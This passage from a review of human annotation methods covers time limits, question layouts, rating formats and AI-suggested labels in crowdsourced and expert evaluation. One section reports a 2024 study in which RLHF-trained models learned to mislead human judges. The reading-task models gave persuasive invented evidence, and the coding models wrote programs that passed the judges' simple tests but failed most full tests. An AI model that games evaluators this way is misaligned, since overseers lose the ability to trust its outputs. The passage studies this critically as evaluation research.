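Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, had people work too fast to be accurate and then corrected the errors statistically. Mechanical Turk workers watched a stream of 100 images, each shown for 100 milliseconds, and pressed the space bar whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. The researchers told them that nobody could react to every target in time. After each press, the screen briefly showed the last four images, because workers otherwise worried that they had pressed too late.

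Workers always pressed the key late. In a calibration task with coloured dot patterns, 1,000 workers pressed it an average of 378 milliseconds after the target appeared, with a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds. By then the stream had moved on by three images. The researchers therefore modelled the delay as a normal distribution, which assigns weight from each press to several earlier images, most of it to the one that appeared about 400 milliseconds before. You can't tell from a single press whether the worker meant that image or one of its neighbours.

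To resolve this, each worker sees the images in a different random order. Suppose that in one worker's stream the dog comes between a bridge and a teapot, and all three get some credit from her press. In the next worker's stream the bridge and the teapot are somewhere else, probably among images that nobody reacts to, while the dog again gets credit. The score of image i adds up the evidence from all workers w:

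score(i) = P(i) × Σ_w P(key presses of w | i shows a dog)

P(i) is the estimated probability, before anyone looks at the image, that it shows a dog. Images that score above a threshold count as showing a dog.

The researchers tried this on 10,000 images with 500 examples of each of three concepts, and on smaller sets of texts. They reported precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). In the table, the figure before each arrow comes from a majority vote of three self-paced workers, and the figure after it comes from five fast workers, or two for article topics.

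| What workers looked for | Seconds per worker and item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.5 → 0.1 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.94 |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 1.7 → 0.1 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.83 |
| People eating breakfast | 1.9 → 0.1 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| All three image concepts | 1.7 → 0.1 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.81 |
| Positive tweets | 4.25 → 0.25 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.84 |
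| Synonyms of a given word | 6.23 → 0.6 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.86 |
| Articles on a given topic | 14.33 → 2 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.81 |

Across the three image concepts, five fast workers matched the 97% precision of three self-paced ones in 0.5 seconds of work per image instead of 5.1. The price was recall. Out of 500 images that they should have found, the self-paced workers found about 480 and the fast ones about 405. These figures correspond to a fall in d′ from about 4.7 to 3.9 and a rise in c from about 0.6 to 1.1, so the fast labels were less discerning and also more reluctant. (The criterion here belongs to the combined labels, and the researchers partly chose it when they set the score threshold.)

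Krishna and colleagues accepted the lower recall because they were building collections of images, and someone who needs more pictures of dogs can put more images through the stream. An organiser checking AI answers for faults doesn't have that option, because the faults that annotators miss reach users. Using more workers per image can recover some of the lost recall. With ten workers, recall rose to 0.96, and the method was still about five times faster than the self-paced one.

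For the images, the researchers calculated P(i) with a classifier they had trained on known examples, while the self-paced labels came from a plain majority vote. Some of the fast workers' apparent precision may therefore be due to the classifier.

Precision on texts also held up within a point, although each text task had only 100 items, too few for a difference that small to be meaningful. The articles averaged 105 words, too many to read in two seconds, so workers were presumably spotting telltale words. That method works well for finding articles about housing but poorly for judging whether they are accurate.

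How well the method works also depends on what people are looking for. When the researchers asked workers to react to images *without* a dog, recall was only 0.31 at 100 milliseconds per image, and reached 0.90 only when they slowed the stream to 500 milliseconds. A dog tends to catch the eye, but confirming that there is no dog means searching the whole picture. Many faults in AI answers also take a full search to confirm, such as a missing warning or a claim that appears nowhere in the source.

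Targets also have to be fairly rare. At 100 milliseconds per image, recall dropped once more than about 35% of the images were targets, because workers could not react to targets so close together. This would not be a problem in a search for rare faults.

Combining labels from several hurried workers corrects errors that differ from person to person. If one worker blinks when an image of a dog appears, the other four will probably catch it. Adding workers helps less when they all tend to miss the same images, and 72% of the images that the fast workers missed were untypical examples of their category. The researchers warned that a collection built this way would contain many labradors but few otterhounds.

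Short time limits work even less well for judging reasoning. People recognise a dog in a fraction of a second, so their sensitivity (d′) is already near its ceiling when the image disappears. Someone checking a calculation has to follow it step by step and may see no evidence of a fault until the last step. If five people get two seconds each, they will all stop near the beginning, so combining their answers isn't equivalent to one person checking for ten seconds.

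The time people need to spot a fake also depends on how good the fake is. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) describes HYPE, a test that rates image generators by how well their images fool people. One version adjusts the viewing time to find the point at which a generator's images look real to people, for example 250 milliseconds. The other has no time limit and counts how often people mistake generated images for real ones or real images for generated ones. The six generators tested are long out of date, but the idea implies that a time limit that works for one model's outputs may be too short for the next model's.

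### Deadlines for judging documents

Judging whether a document is relevant to a search query resembles rating chatbot answers more than spotting dogs does. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) compared relevance labels from crowdworkers, made with and without time limits, with those of professional assessors. The crowdworkers agreed with the professionals more when they had a time limit, and most when it was 25 to 30 seconds per document.

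Maddalena, in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiments, suggests that a generous time allowance may encourage distraction or attract lazy workers. A deadline may therefore improve labels by changing who takes the job and how closely they attend to it, even though it also limits how much they can read. This is plausible for anonymous workers on a large platform, but it gives little reason to expect the same benefit with a small group of people whom the organiser has vetted.

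Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, found that time limits made people faster and had no significant effect on the quality of their judgements. Judgements based on a paragraph-long excerpt were as good as those based on the full document, and usually better. The two research projects reached different conclusions about whether deadlines help, but neither found that moderate deadlines did harm.

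The excerpt result may explain this. If one paragraph is enough to judge a document's relevance, an assessor can skip most of the text without losing much evidence. But an annotator looking for a single false sentence can't safely skip anything, so 25 to 30 seconds would be a risky time limit for that task.

### When annotators choose their own speed

In these experiments, the researchers set the time limits. In most labelling jobs, annotators work at their own pace and the platform records how long they take. Organisers often treat a very short time as a sign of a bad label. We can't tell from these records what a deadline would do, because people who answer in three seconds may be careless, expert, or labelling easy items, and forcing them to wait would change none of this.

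Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, analysed about 23,000 labels by workers in India and the United States. The workers decided whether a web page described a person, place or other thing named in a news article, and expert editors supplied gold labels. Very fast and very slow labels were less accurate. Precision and recall were higher for labels that took more than 80 seconds but less than 10 minutes in India, or less than 25 minutes in the United States.

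Such a question doesn't take 25 minutes to answer. The clock ran from when a worker accepted the task until they submitted it, so the slowest times probably include breaks or other work. A very long time is therefore weak evidence of how carefully someone thought.

The pattern also disappears for many individual items. Venanzi and colleagues looked at 13 items with at least ten labels each. Slower workers were significantly more accurate on three and significantly less accurate on two, and there was no clear relationship on the other eight. The best labels for a page about Switzerland took between 5 and 20 seconds, presumably because the web address alone gave the answer. Discarding every label that took under 80 seconds would have removed them. "Southern Avenue" was more ambiguous, and a worker might have had to open the page.

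The researchers therefore built a model that estimates a separate time window for each item. A label made outside the window is more likely to be treated as careless, and so as carrying no information about the right answer. The model also estimates how often each worker makes a genuine attempt, and how accurate they are when they do. On the researchers' data, it was up to 11% more accurate than methods that ignored time. However, it needs several labels per item to estimate a normal time.

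Experience makes the times even harder to interpret. Maddalena, Roitero and Demartini (2020), in *Crowd worker strategies in relevance judgment tasks*, recorded clicks and keystrokes and found that some workers finish sooner because they use keyboard shortcuts and similar tricks. These workers save time on the mechanics of the task, so a simple speed check would penalise them for using the keyboard efficiently.

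In a recent dataset, annotators' speed and agreement changed at different times. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes how three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral, with two further options for odd cases. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds in the sixth. Most of that speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement stayed high. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, when kappa fell from 0.82 to 0.64, after the annotators had stopped getting faster. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on.

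Agreement was higher when the three people labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar frame of mind. The annotators could not see one another's labels in the software, but people sitting together and talking would produce the same pattern, and 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task with a fuzzy line between negative and neutral. The later batches were also more spread out in time, so the effects of tiredness and scheduling are hard to separate.

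In this study, two of the three annotators gave increasingly long runs of the same label in the later batches, which may be a better warning sign than speed. This suggests that organisers who track only speed may miss a decline. The study measured agreement among the three annotators, so it can't show whether faster labels were less accurate.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on evaluating AI outputs under a time limit. The experiment tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings.

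The study used two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. People judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

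The judges were more carefully selected than typical crowdworkers. The 35 people who judged the reading answers were native English speakers hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten who judged programs were computing and electronics students with Python experience. All had passed a trial round that removed careless and inaccurate judges, and they earned more for correct judgements.

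The training used three rewards. For the reading questions, one reward came from a model of earlier human judgements on the same kind of question, and another from a model of Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. "False approvals" in the table are wrong outputs that people judged correct.

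| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after training | False approvals, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, but people approved their outputs more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively. Approving a faulty program counts as a miss, so people's sensitivity to faulty programs fell from about 70% to 52%.

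An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between two options. The scoring may partly explain this. People could answer "not sure", which the researchers counted as disapproval, so they marked anyone who was unsure about a right answer as wrong.

The program figures suggest that the judges became worse at telling right from wrong, not just more lenient in general. Each extra approval adds an error if the program is faulty and removes one if it is sound. Approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so if the share of sound programs stayed the same, practically all the extra approvals went to faulty ones. The judges approved sound programs about as often as before, which means that d′, the measure of how well they told sound programs from faulty ones, fell.

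Lack of effort doesn't explain the judges' mistakes. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Those programs were harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges had to rely on their tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the judge rejected it after the first test. In the reading task, the trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, which fits readers' tendency to judge accuracy by surface cues.

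The size of these effects may not generalise to other settings. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing exactly the kind of test that people were going to use, so it is not surprising that it became good at passing them. In the reading task, the paper lists the model's training input as the question and the two options, without the passage. If that list is complete, the model could do little more than guess at the answer, and arguing more persuasively was the easiest way to get a higher reward. However, Wen and colleagues also report that the model picked misleading fragments out of the passage, which is hard to reconcile with the passage being missing. A model that can look up the answer might become more accurate instead. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and false approvals increased much less.

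The study varied the model and kept the time limit the same, so it can't show that hurried annotators make bad labels, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of this. To measure the effect of time, the researchers would have had to randomly assign annotators limits of, say, 3, 10 and 30 minutes to label the same outputs.

For the reading questions, though, the limit was probably a large part of the problem. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. To finish one in three minutes, a judge would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, several times faster than most people read. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people can evidently find the answers when they have enough time. An error rate of around 40% before any of the training suggests that many of the judges didn't have enough time.

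## How the question and the screen layout change errors

Even annotators with plenty of time can label the same item differently if the organiser changes how she asks about it. She can ask about one fault or fifty, on one screen or several, and she can ask for a yes or no, a score, a choice between two answers, or the exact words that are wrong.

### Many questions on one screen

*Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) tested how many questions to ask annotators each time they watch a video. Mechanical Turk workers watched videos of household activities, each about 30 seconds long and played at double speed, and ticked the activities they saw. The 157 possible activities, such as putting a cup somewhere, fell under 52 main questions. Watching took about 14 seconds and each question added little more than one second, so an annotator who answers only one question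 per viewing spends most of her time watching.

The table compares the two extremes on 140 videos. Recall is sensitivity, and precision is the share of ticks that were correct.

| Questions per viewing | Minutes per video for all 52 questions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.61 | 56.3% | 81.0% |
| 52 | 1.10 | 45.0% | 86.4% |

Workers missed more activities with the long list because they couldn't keep 52 questions in mind while watching. Recall dropped sharply once there were more than five to seven questions. But a smaller share of the ticks on the long list was wrong. Sigurdsson and colleagues suggest that people who see one question per video answer "no" almost every time, worry that they are doing the job badly, and tick an activity they only suspect is there. People who see 52 questions, they suggest, soon find a few activities and feel satisfied.

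Workers gave an average of 5.36 "yes" answers per video with single questions and 3.62 with the long list. If the published precision applies to these answers, wrong "yes" answers fell from about 1.0 to 0.5 per video. Assuming that about six of the 52 activities were present in each video, sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 2.2 while the response criterion (c) rose from about 0.9 to 1.2. On these rough figures, the long list made workers more reluctant to answer "yes" but no worse at recognising activities.

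Sigurdsson and colleagues recommend the long list anyway, because it is so quick that several workers can go through each video. Suppose each worker independently finds a share r of the activities, and an activity counts as present if at least one of n workers ticks it. Then

recall after n passes = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.45, seven passes should find about 98% of the activities in less time than one round of single questions.

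In a later comparison, recall was 76.7% after three quick passes and 85.3% after five. It would have reached about 91% after five if workers had missed activities independently, so some activities were evidently hard for everyone to notice. Three quick passes were still better than one round of single questions. They took 3.8 minutes per video, with a precision of 83.8%, while the single questions took 7.1 minutes and reached a recall of only 66.7%, with a precision of 83.0%. The researchers had already improved the single-question version by mixing in questions whose answer they knew to be "yes", which had raised both recall and precision in an earlier test.

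The advantage of the long list was greatest for the longest videos and almost disappeared for the shortest. Long AI answers also take time to read, so a long list might help there too. However, the workers needed only about a second per question, because they already knew from watching the video whether they had seen the activity. Checking an AI answer for a wrong date and checking it for a missing warning are separate tasks, and if each takes minutes, reading the answer only once saves little time.

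Counting a single tick as enough also works only when false ticks are rare. The video workers wrongly ticked roughly 1% of absent activities, while the annotator in the 1,000-answer example wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. If five people with her error rates judged every answer independently and one flag was enough, they would catch nearly all 50 faulty answers but also flag about 389 of the 950 sound ones.

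Sigurdsson and colleagues found that workers labelled videos less accurately and more slowly when they had to answer yes or no to every question. In their test on 100 videos with 26 questions per screen, the requirement cut recall from 63.3% to 55.7% and precision from 88.8% to 84.6%, and raised the time from 1.6 to 2.2 minutes. Workers found fewer real activities and ticked more false ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. The researchers concluded that people do better if they concentrate on the video and skim the questions. Asking workers to describe the video in about 20 words added 36 seconds and made almost no difference to accuracy.

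### One labelling task in five layouts

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found in *Annotation Sensitivity* that five screen layouts produced different shares of tweets labelled offensive. They had 917 Prolific workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could receive both labels. They randomly assigned each worker to one layout, and three workers per layout labelled each tweet.

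| Layout | Labels of "offensive" | Labels of "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

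Workers applied each label least often when the two questions were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that some workers ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the two options together made them think more about the difference between them. Workers who went through all the tweets twice applied each label less often when it came second, perhaps because they were tired. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

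The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which workers called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% or 35.4% when the questions were on separate screens. The one-screen layout produced the most "offensive" labels in that experiment but the fewest in the later one.

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout and tested every version on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on one-screen labels did worst on offensive language. But four-fifths of the test labels came from layouts that separated the questions, so that model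 may have scored low only because the one-screen labels differed from the rest.

The majority labels from any two layouts agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would have appeared even with the same layout, because each majority came from just three people and the researchers had deliberately included many disputed tweets. They didn't run any layout twice, so we can't tell how much. The study had no gold labels to show which layout was best, and the researchers suggest using a mixture of layouts.

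Factual questions, such as "Is the date in this sentence correct?", may be less sensitive to these choices than opinion questions, such as "Is this offensive?" Survey researchers have found that wording and order affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements, although the two questions are logically equivalent.

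Drawing on survey practice, Eckman and colleagues recommend putting definitions on the screen rather than behind a link, and asking about only one thing per question. "Is this answer accurate and polite?" has no good reply if the answer is accurate but rude. They also advise giving each annotator the items in a different random order, because a judgement can shift towards or away from the previous item.

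### Scores, comparisons and marked errors

A yes/no question requires the annotator to choose a threshold. If she gives a score, the organiser can choose the threshold afterwards. If she picks the better of two answers, she doesn't need one. Suppose one answer is faulty and the other is sound, and she picks whichever gives her the less faulty impression. Under signal detection theory, she is right with probability

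Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With a d′ of 1.81 this is 90%, compared with the earlier figure of 82% for yes/no judgements.

That advantage helps little in finding rare faults. If 5% of answers are faulty, about 90% of random pairs contain two sound answers, and choosing between them gives no information about faults. In about one pair in 400, both answers are faulty, and a forced choice makes one of them the winner.

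Researchers in machine translation have compared several formats directly. Freitag and colleagues' professionals marked and categorised errors using a method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler version, ESA, in which annotators mark faulty words as a minor or major error, without a category, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. To test whether annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words.

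| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators marked the inserted fault | 56% | 76% |
| The damaged version got a worse score than the original | 86% | 78% |
| Average of annotators' median times per segment | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |

ESA annotators left 44% of the inserted faults unmarked, a large share given that the faults were random words in the middle of a translation. Their scores suggest that they noticed many of these faults without marking them. An organiser who collects only marks may therefore overestimate how much annotators overlook. The format may not explain the whole difference between the two groups, because the MQM annotators were specialists in that method, while the ESA annotators were translators or bilingual speakers.

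The choice of annotators affected the number of marks far more than the format did. MQM specialists in an earlier evaluation marked 3.37 errors per segment in the same translations, while Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators marked 0.53. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, mention the hypothesis that experts rarely mark something that isn't an error but vary in how many errors they find. The sixfold gap fits this hypothesis, though it would also arise if the earlier group had marked many harmless phrases. Either way, an unmarked passage may well contain an error.

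Marking errors first may also make the overall score more useful. Kocmi and colleagues used the earlier specialists' ranking of translation systems as their standard. ESA scores and the new MQM annotations each put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as that ranking. Scores from other annotators, who had not marked errors, matched it less closely. In this comparison too, the annotators differed as well as the format.

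*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats using the same professional translators: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. Agreement on which translation was better was highest when the translators marked errors side by side. For English to German, alpha was 0.36 for side-by-side marking, 0.23 for marking one translation at a time, and 0.24 for choosing without marking. For Chinese to English, the values were closer, at 0.25, 0.22 and 0.24 in the same order. Choosing without marking cost about a third less than marking one translation at a time.

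The side-by-side layout also made translators more consistent. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. If a translator labels the same error differently in two translations, at least one of the labels is wrong. But consistency also rose from 27% to 47% for pairs of translations that the translators never saw together. Song and colleagues think practice in comparing translations had sharpened the translators' standards, but they had collected the single-translation labels a year earlier, so general experience may explain part of the gain.

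When Song and colleagues reviewed a sample of 50 segments from one Chinese-to-English system, they found many accuracy errors that the translators had marked when working side by side but had overlooked before. This suggests that translators miss fewer errors when they see translations side by side. The results of Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, suggest the opposite. In that study, professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations from ten sources, including recent language models and a human translator, with one to four translations on the screen.

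| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 points |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at a time, which saved 31% of the time and gave the smallest gap between annotators. But annotators also marked about a fifth fewer errors than with one translation, and the average score of all ten sources went up. They may have stopped marking harmless phrases, or they may have read less carefully and missed real errors. Either would make them look more lenient and could bring their scores closer together.

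Annotators may not need to see outputs side by side to get some of the benefit of comparison. Riley and colleagues recommend giving all the translations of a text to the same annotator, even one at a time, so that a strict or lenient annotator affects every system equally. When they simulated repeated evaluations, this method produced the same rankings more often, which shows that the rankings were more stable but not that they were correct.

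Finer scales let annotators express smaller differences but can be harder to use. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared scales with 3, 6 and 100 levels for judging the truth of statements. As the scale got finer, the share of crowdworkers who failed the quality checks rose from 12% to 14% to 22%, and the share who finished the task fell from 35% to 33% to 25%. Written descriptions of the score ranges may help. Zouhar and colleagues combined such descriptions with steps of five points, clearer guidelines and a tutorial, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The annotators also marked more errors per segment, 3.5, up from 2.8.

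*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings of chatbot answers on a scale of 1 to 7 with direct choices between two answers, where annotators could also say "equal". The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model that is now out of date. The ratings and the direct choices gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. Much of this is probably ordinary disagreement between annotators, because those who used the same comparison format agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side said "equal".

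The evaluation format still affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model improved it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who tests with only one format could conclude that a model is better when its training format merely matches the test format.

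Of these layout and format experiments, only the video study measured both kinds of error, though it reported precision rather than specificity, which would have been more direct. Kocmi and colleagues inserted faults, so they could measure misses but not false alarms. Kern and colleagues, Song and colleagues, Zouhar and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues had no gold labels. They relied on agreement, consistency or how often people used a label, and these measures don't show which kind of error changed. Researchers would need to give people both answers with known faults and answers that specialists have confirmed as sound to find that out.

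### "Unsure" answers and the cost of each error

An "unsure" option gives the annotator two thresholds, one for flagging an output and one for passing it. The effect on errors depends on how the organiser handles the "unsure" answers that fall between the two thresholds.

Suppose the annotator in the 1,000-answer example says "unsure" about 10 faulty answers and 100 sound ones. Without that option, she would have flagged half of each group and passed the rest. With it, her definite labels include 30 caught faults, 10 misses and 45 false alarms.

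| What happens to the 110 "unsure" answers | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser counts them as flags | 40 | 145 |
| The organiser counts them as passes | 30 | 45 |
| A specialist labels them all correctly | 40 | 45 |

If the organiser discards them, the error rate on the remaining answers falls from 11% to 6%, although the annotator is no better at finding faults. The answers that nobody labelled are also likely to be the hardest ones. In *Millionaire* (2018), workers who could skip speech clips gave very few wrong answers, mainly because most skipped the difficult clips and answered a few easy ones. The paper's alternative, offering workers hints, produced a higher percentage of correct answers on all three tasks tested.

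Skipping can still improve the final labels when several people judge each item, because it removes guesses from the vote. *Double or Nothing* (2014) combined a skip option with a payment rule designed for it. Workers made significantly fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and majority votes of 3 to 11 workers were in most cases more accurate than without skipping. However, *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that workers must also be paid for an honest "unsure", so the same budget buys fewer usable labels.

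An organiser can also keep the options unchanged and explain which error matters more. Suppose she tells the annotator that a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm, and this raises sensitivity from 70% to 85% but lowers specificity from 90% to 75%. The table gives the expected results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught (of 50) | 35 | 42.5 |
| False alarms (of 950) | 95 | 237.5 |
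| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 75.5% |

The annotator catches 7.5 more faults but also flags 142.5 more sound answers, or 19 for each extra fault. Her d′ hardly changes, from 1.81 to 1.71, while c moves from 0.38 to −0.18, so she has mostly become more willing to flag answers. If a specialist needs three minutes to check each flag, the 150 extra flags take seven and a half hours, or an hour for each extra fault. That is worthwhile if the fault is a dangerous drug dose, but hard to justify if it is a misspelt name. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were faulty, the same instruction would add only one false alarm for each extra fault caught.

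"When in doubt, flag" conveys little of this. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above

1 / (1 + k)

With k = 19, the threshold is 5%, so an annotator who follows the rule should flag an answer even if she is 90% sure it is sound, although few people who were that sure would say they were in doubt.

Sigurdsson and colleagues told their video workers, "If there is any doubt, check it anyway for good measure." A single pass still missed roughly half of the activities. All the layouts used this instruction, so we can't tell from the experiment whether recall would have been lower without it. The studies of jury instructions suggest such wording can change people's thresholds, but an organiser would need items with known answers to measure by how much. She could also ask workers for a probability instead of a verdict and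 set the threshold herself.

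## How machine suggestions change human labels

An organiser can also have a model suggest a label for each item before the annotator judges it. This should save her work, and the model may flag faults that she would miss, but her label no longer reflects only her own judgement. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found anchoring among analysts drawing up lists of topics. Those who saw a language model's suggestions produced different lists from those who didn't, even though they questioned some of its labels and stressed that its output needed refining by hand.

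### From suggestion to final label

The most direct form of help is a pre-filled label. If an item is already marked "sound", the annotator can keep that label or change it. If she does nothing, the label stays, whether it is right or wrong.

When there are many possible labels, the software can also shorten the list. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface* (2021) tested an assistant that recommended a label and narrowed the choice to the most probable ones. Its 54 participants became faster and more accurate. But if the right label isn't on the short list, the annotator has to notice that it's missing and look for it.

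Batch labelling applies one decision to a group of items that the software predicts will share a label. An annotator can mark 20 answers as sound with one click, which works well if they all are. But if two contain a wrong date, the click approves those too, and the annotator may never have opened them. *AI-Assisted Human Labeling* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2021) compared batch labelling with labelling one record at a time, using 156 Mechanical Turk workers, and examined how the algorithm's quality affected workers' overreliance on it. An organiser trying out such a tool should include some badly sorted groups, because a trial with only good ones mostly measures the time saved.

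When a model highlights a passage, the annotator still makes the judgment. She finds a fault sooner if the model highlights the sentence containing it. If the highlighted sentence is harmless, she can read it and move on, so the greater danger is probably that she skims the rest and misses a fault there.

A written critique gives the labeller a claim she can test, such as "this function fails when the list is empty". If the claim is true, it can help her catch a fault she would have missed. If it is false, she either spends time checking it or believes it without checking and raises a false alarm. A critique that doesn't mention a fault may also lead her to think there is none.

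Suppose an annotator has to label answers as faulty or sound, and accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 60% of incorrect ones. With only two labels, rejecting a suggestion means choosing the other one. A rejected correct suggestion therefore becomes an error, and a rejected incorrect suggestion becomes a correct label. If the machine's accuracy is a, then

final accuracy = 0.9a + 0.4(1 − a)

The table shows the results for a good machine and a weak one. The third column assumes that whenever a specialist rejects the machine's suggestion, her own label is correct. The last column uses the two-label rule again and shows how often the machine's labels match her final ones.

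| Machine's accuracy | Final accuracy | Final accuracy with a specialist | Match between machine and final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 94% | 87% |
| 60% | 70% | 76% | 78% |

If she would be right 80% of the time without help, the good machine raises her accuracy by five points, although the organiser would get more accurate labels by using the machine alone. The weak machine lowers her accuracy by ten points. Without the specialist, her review improves on the machine's own labels only if the machine is right less than 80% of the time. With more than two labels, the results could be worse, because she might replace one wrong label with another. The example also ignores the possibility that she trusts a weak machine less than a good one, which could make the results better.

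Adding more annotators doesn't necessarily keep wrong machine suggestions out of the final labels. If five people each independently have a 60% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, a majority will accept it 68% of the time. A majority vote mainly corrects random errors, and *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that errors are more systematic when annotators correct machine labels than when they work alone.

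### An experiment with suggested themes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions change people's labels. They registered their hypotheses in advance and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 Prolific workers. Most of the workers labelled excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about vaccines and health during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each of the 200 excerpts, choosing any number of 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

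A control group worked without help. Another group saw GPT-4's suggestions listed below the excerpt, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth found the suggested labels already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

The suggestions did not make people faster. The control group averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 66 seconds for the group with highlighted labels and 78 or 79 for those who saw a list. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time. Suggestions can save time when people have to search a long list for one label, but these workers had to read the excerpt and consider every theme anyway.

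People who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed simple check questions about as often as people who saw none. The researchers chose those questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so the questions could reveal inattention but not a subtle loss of judgement.

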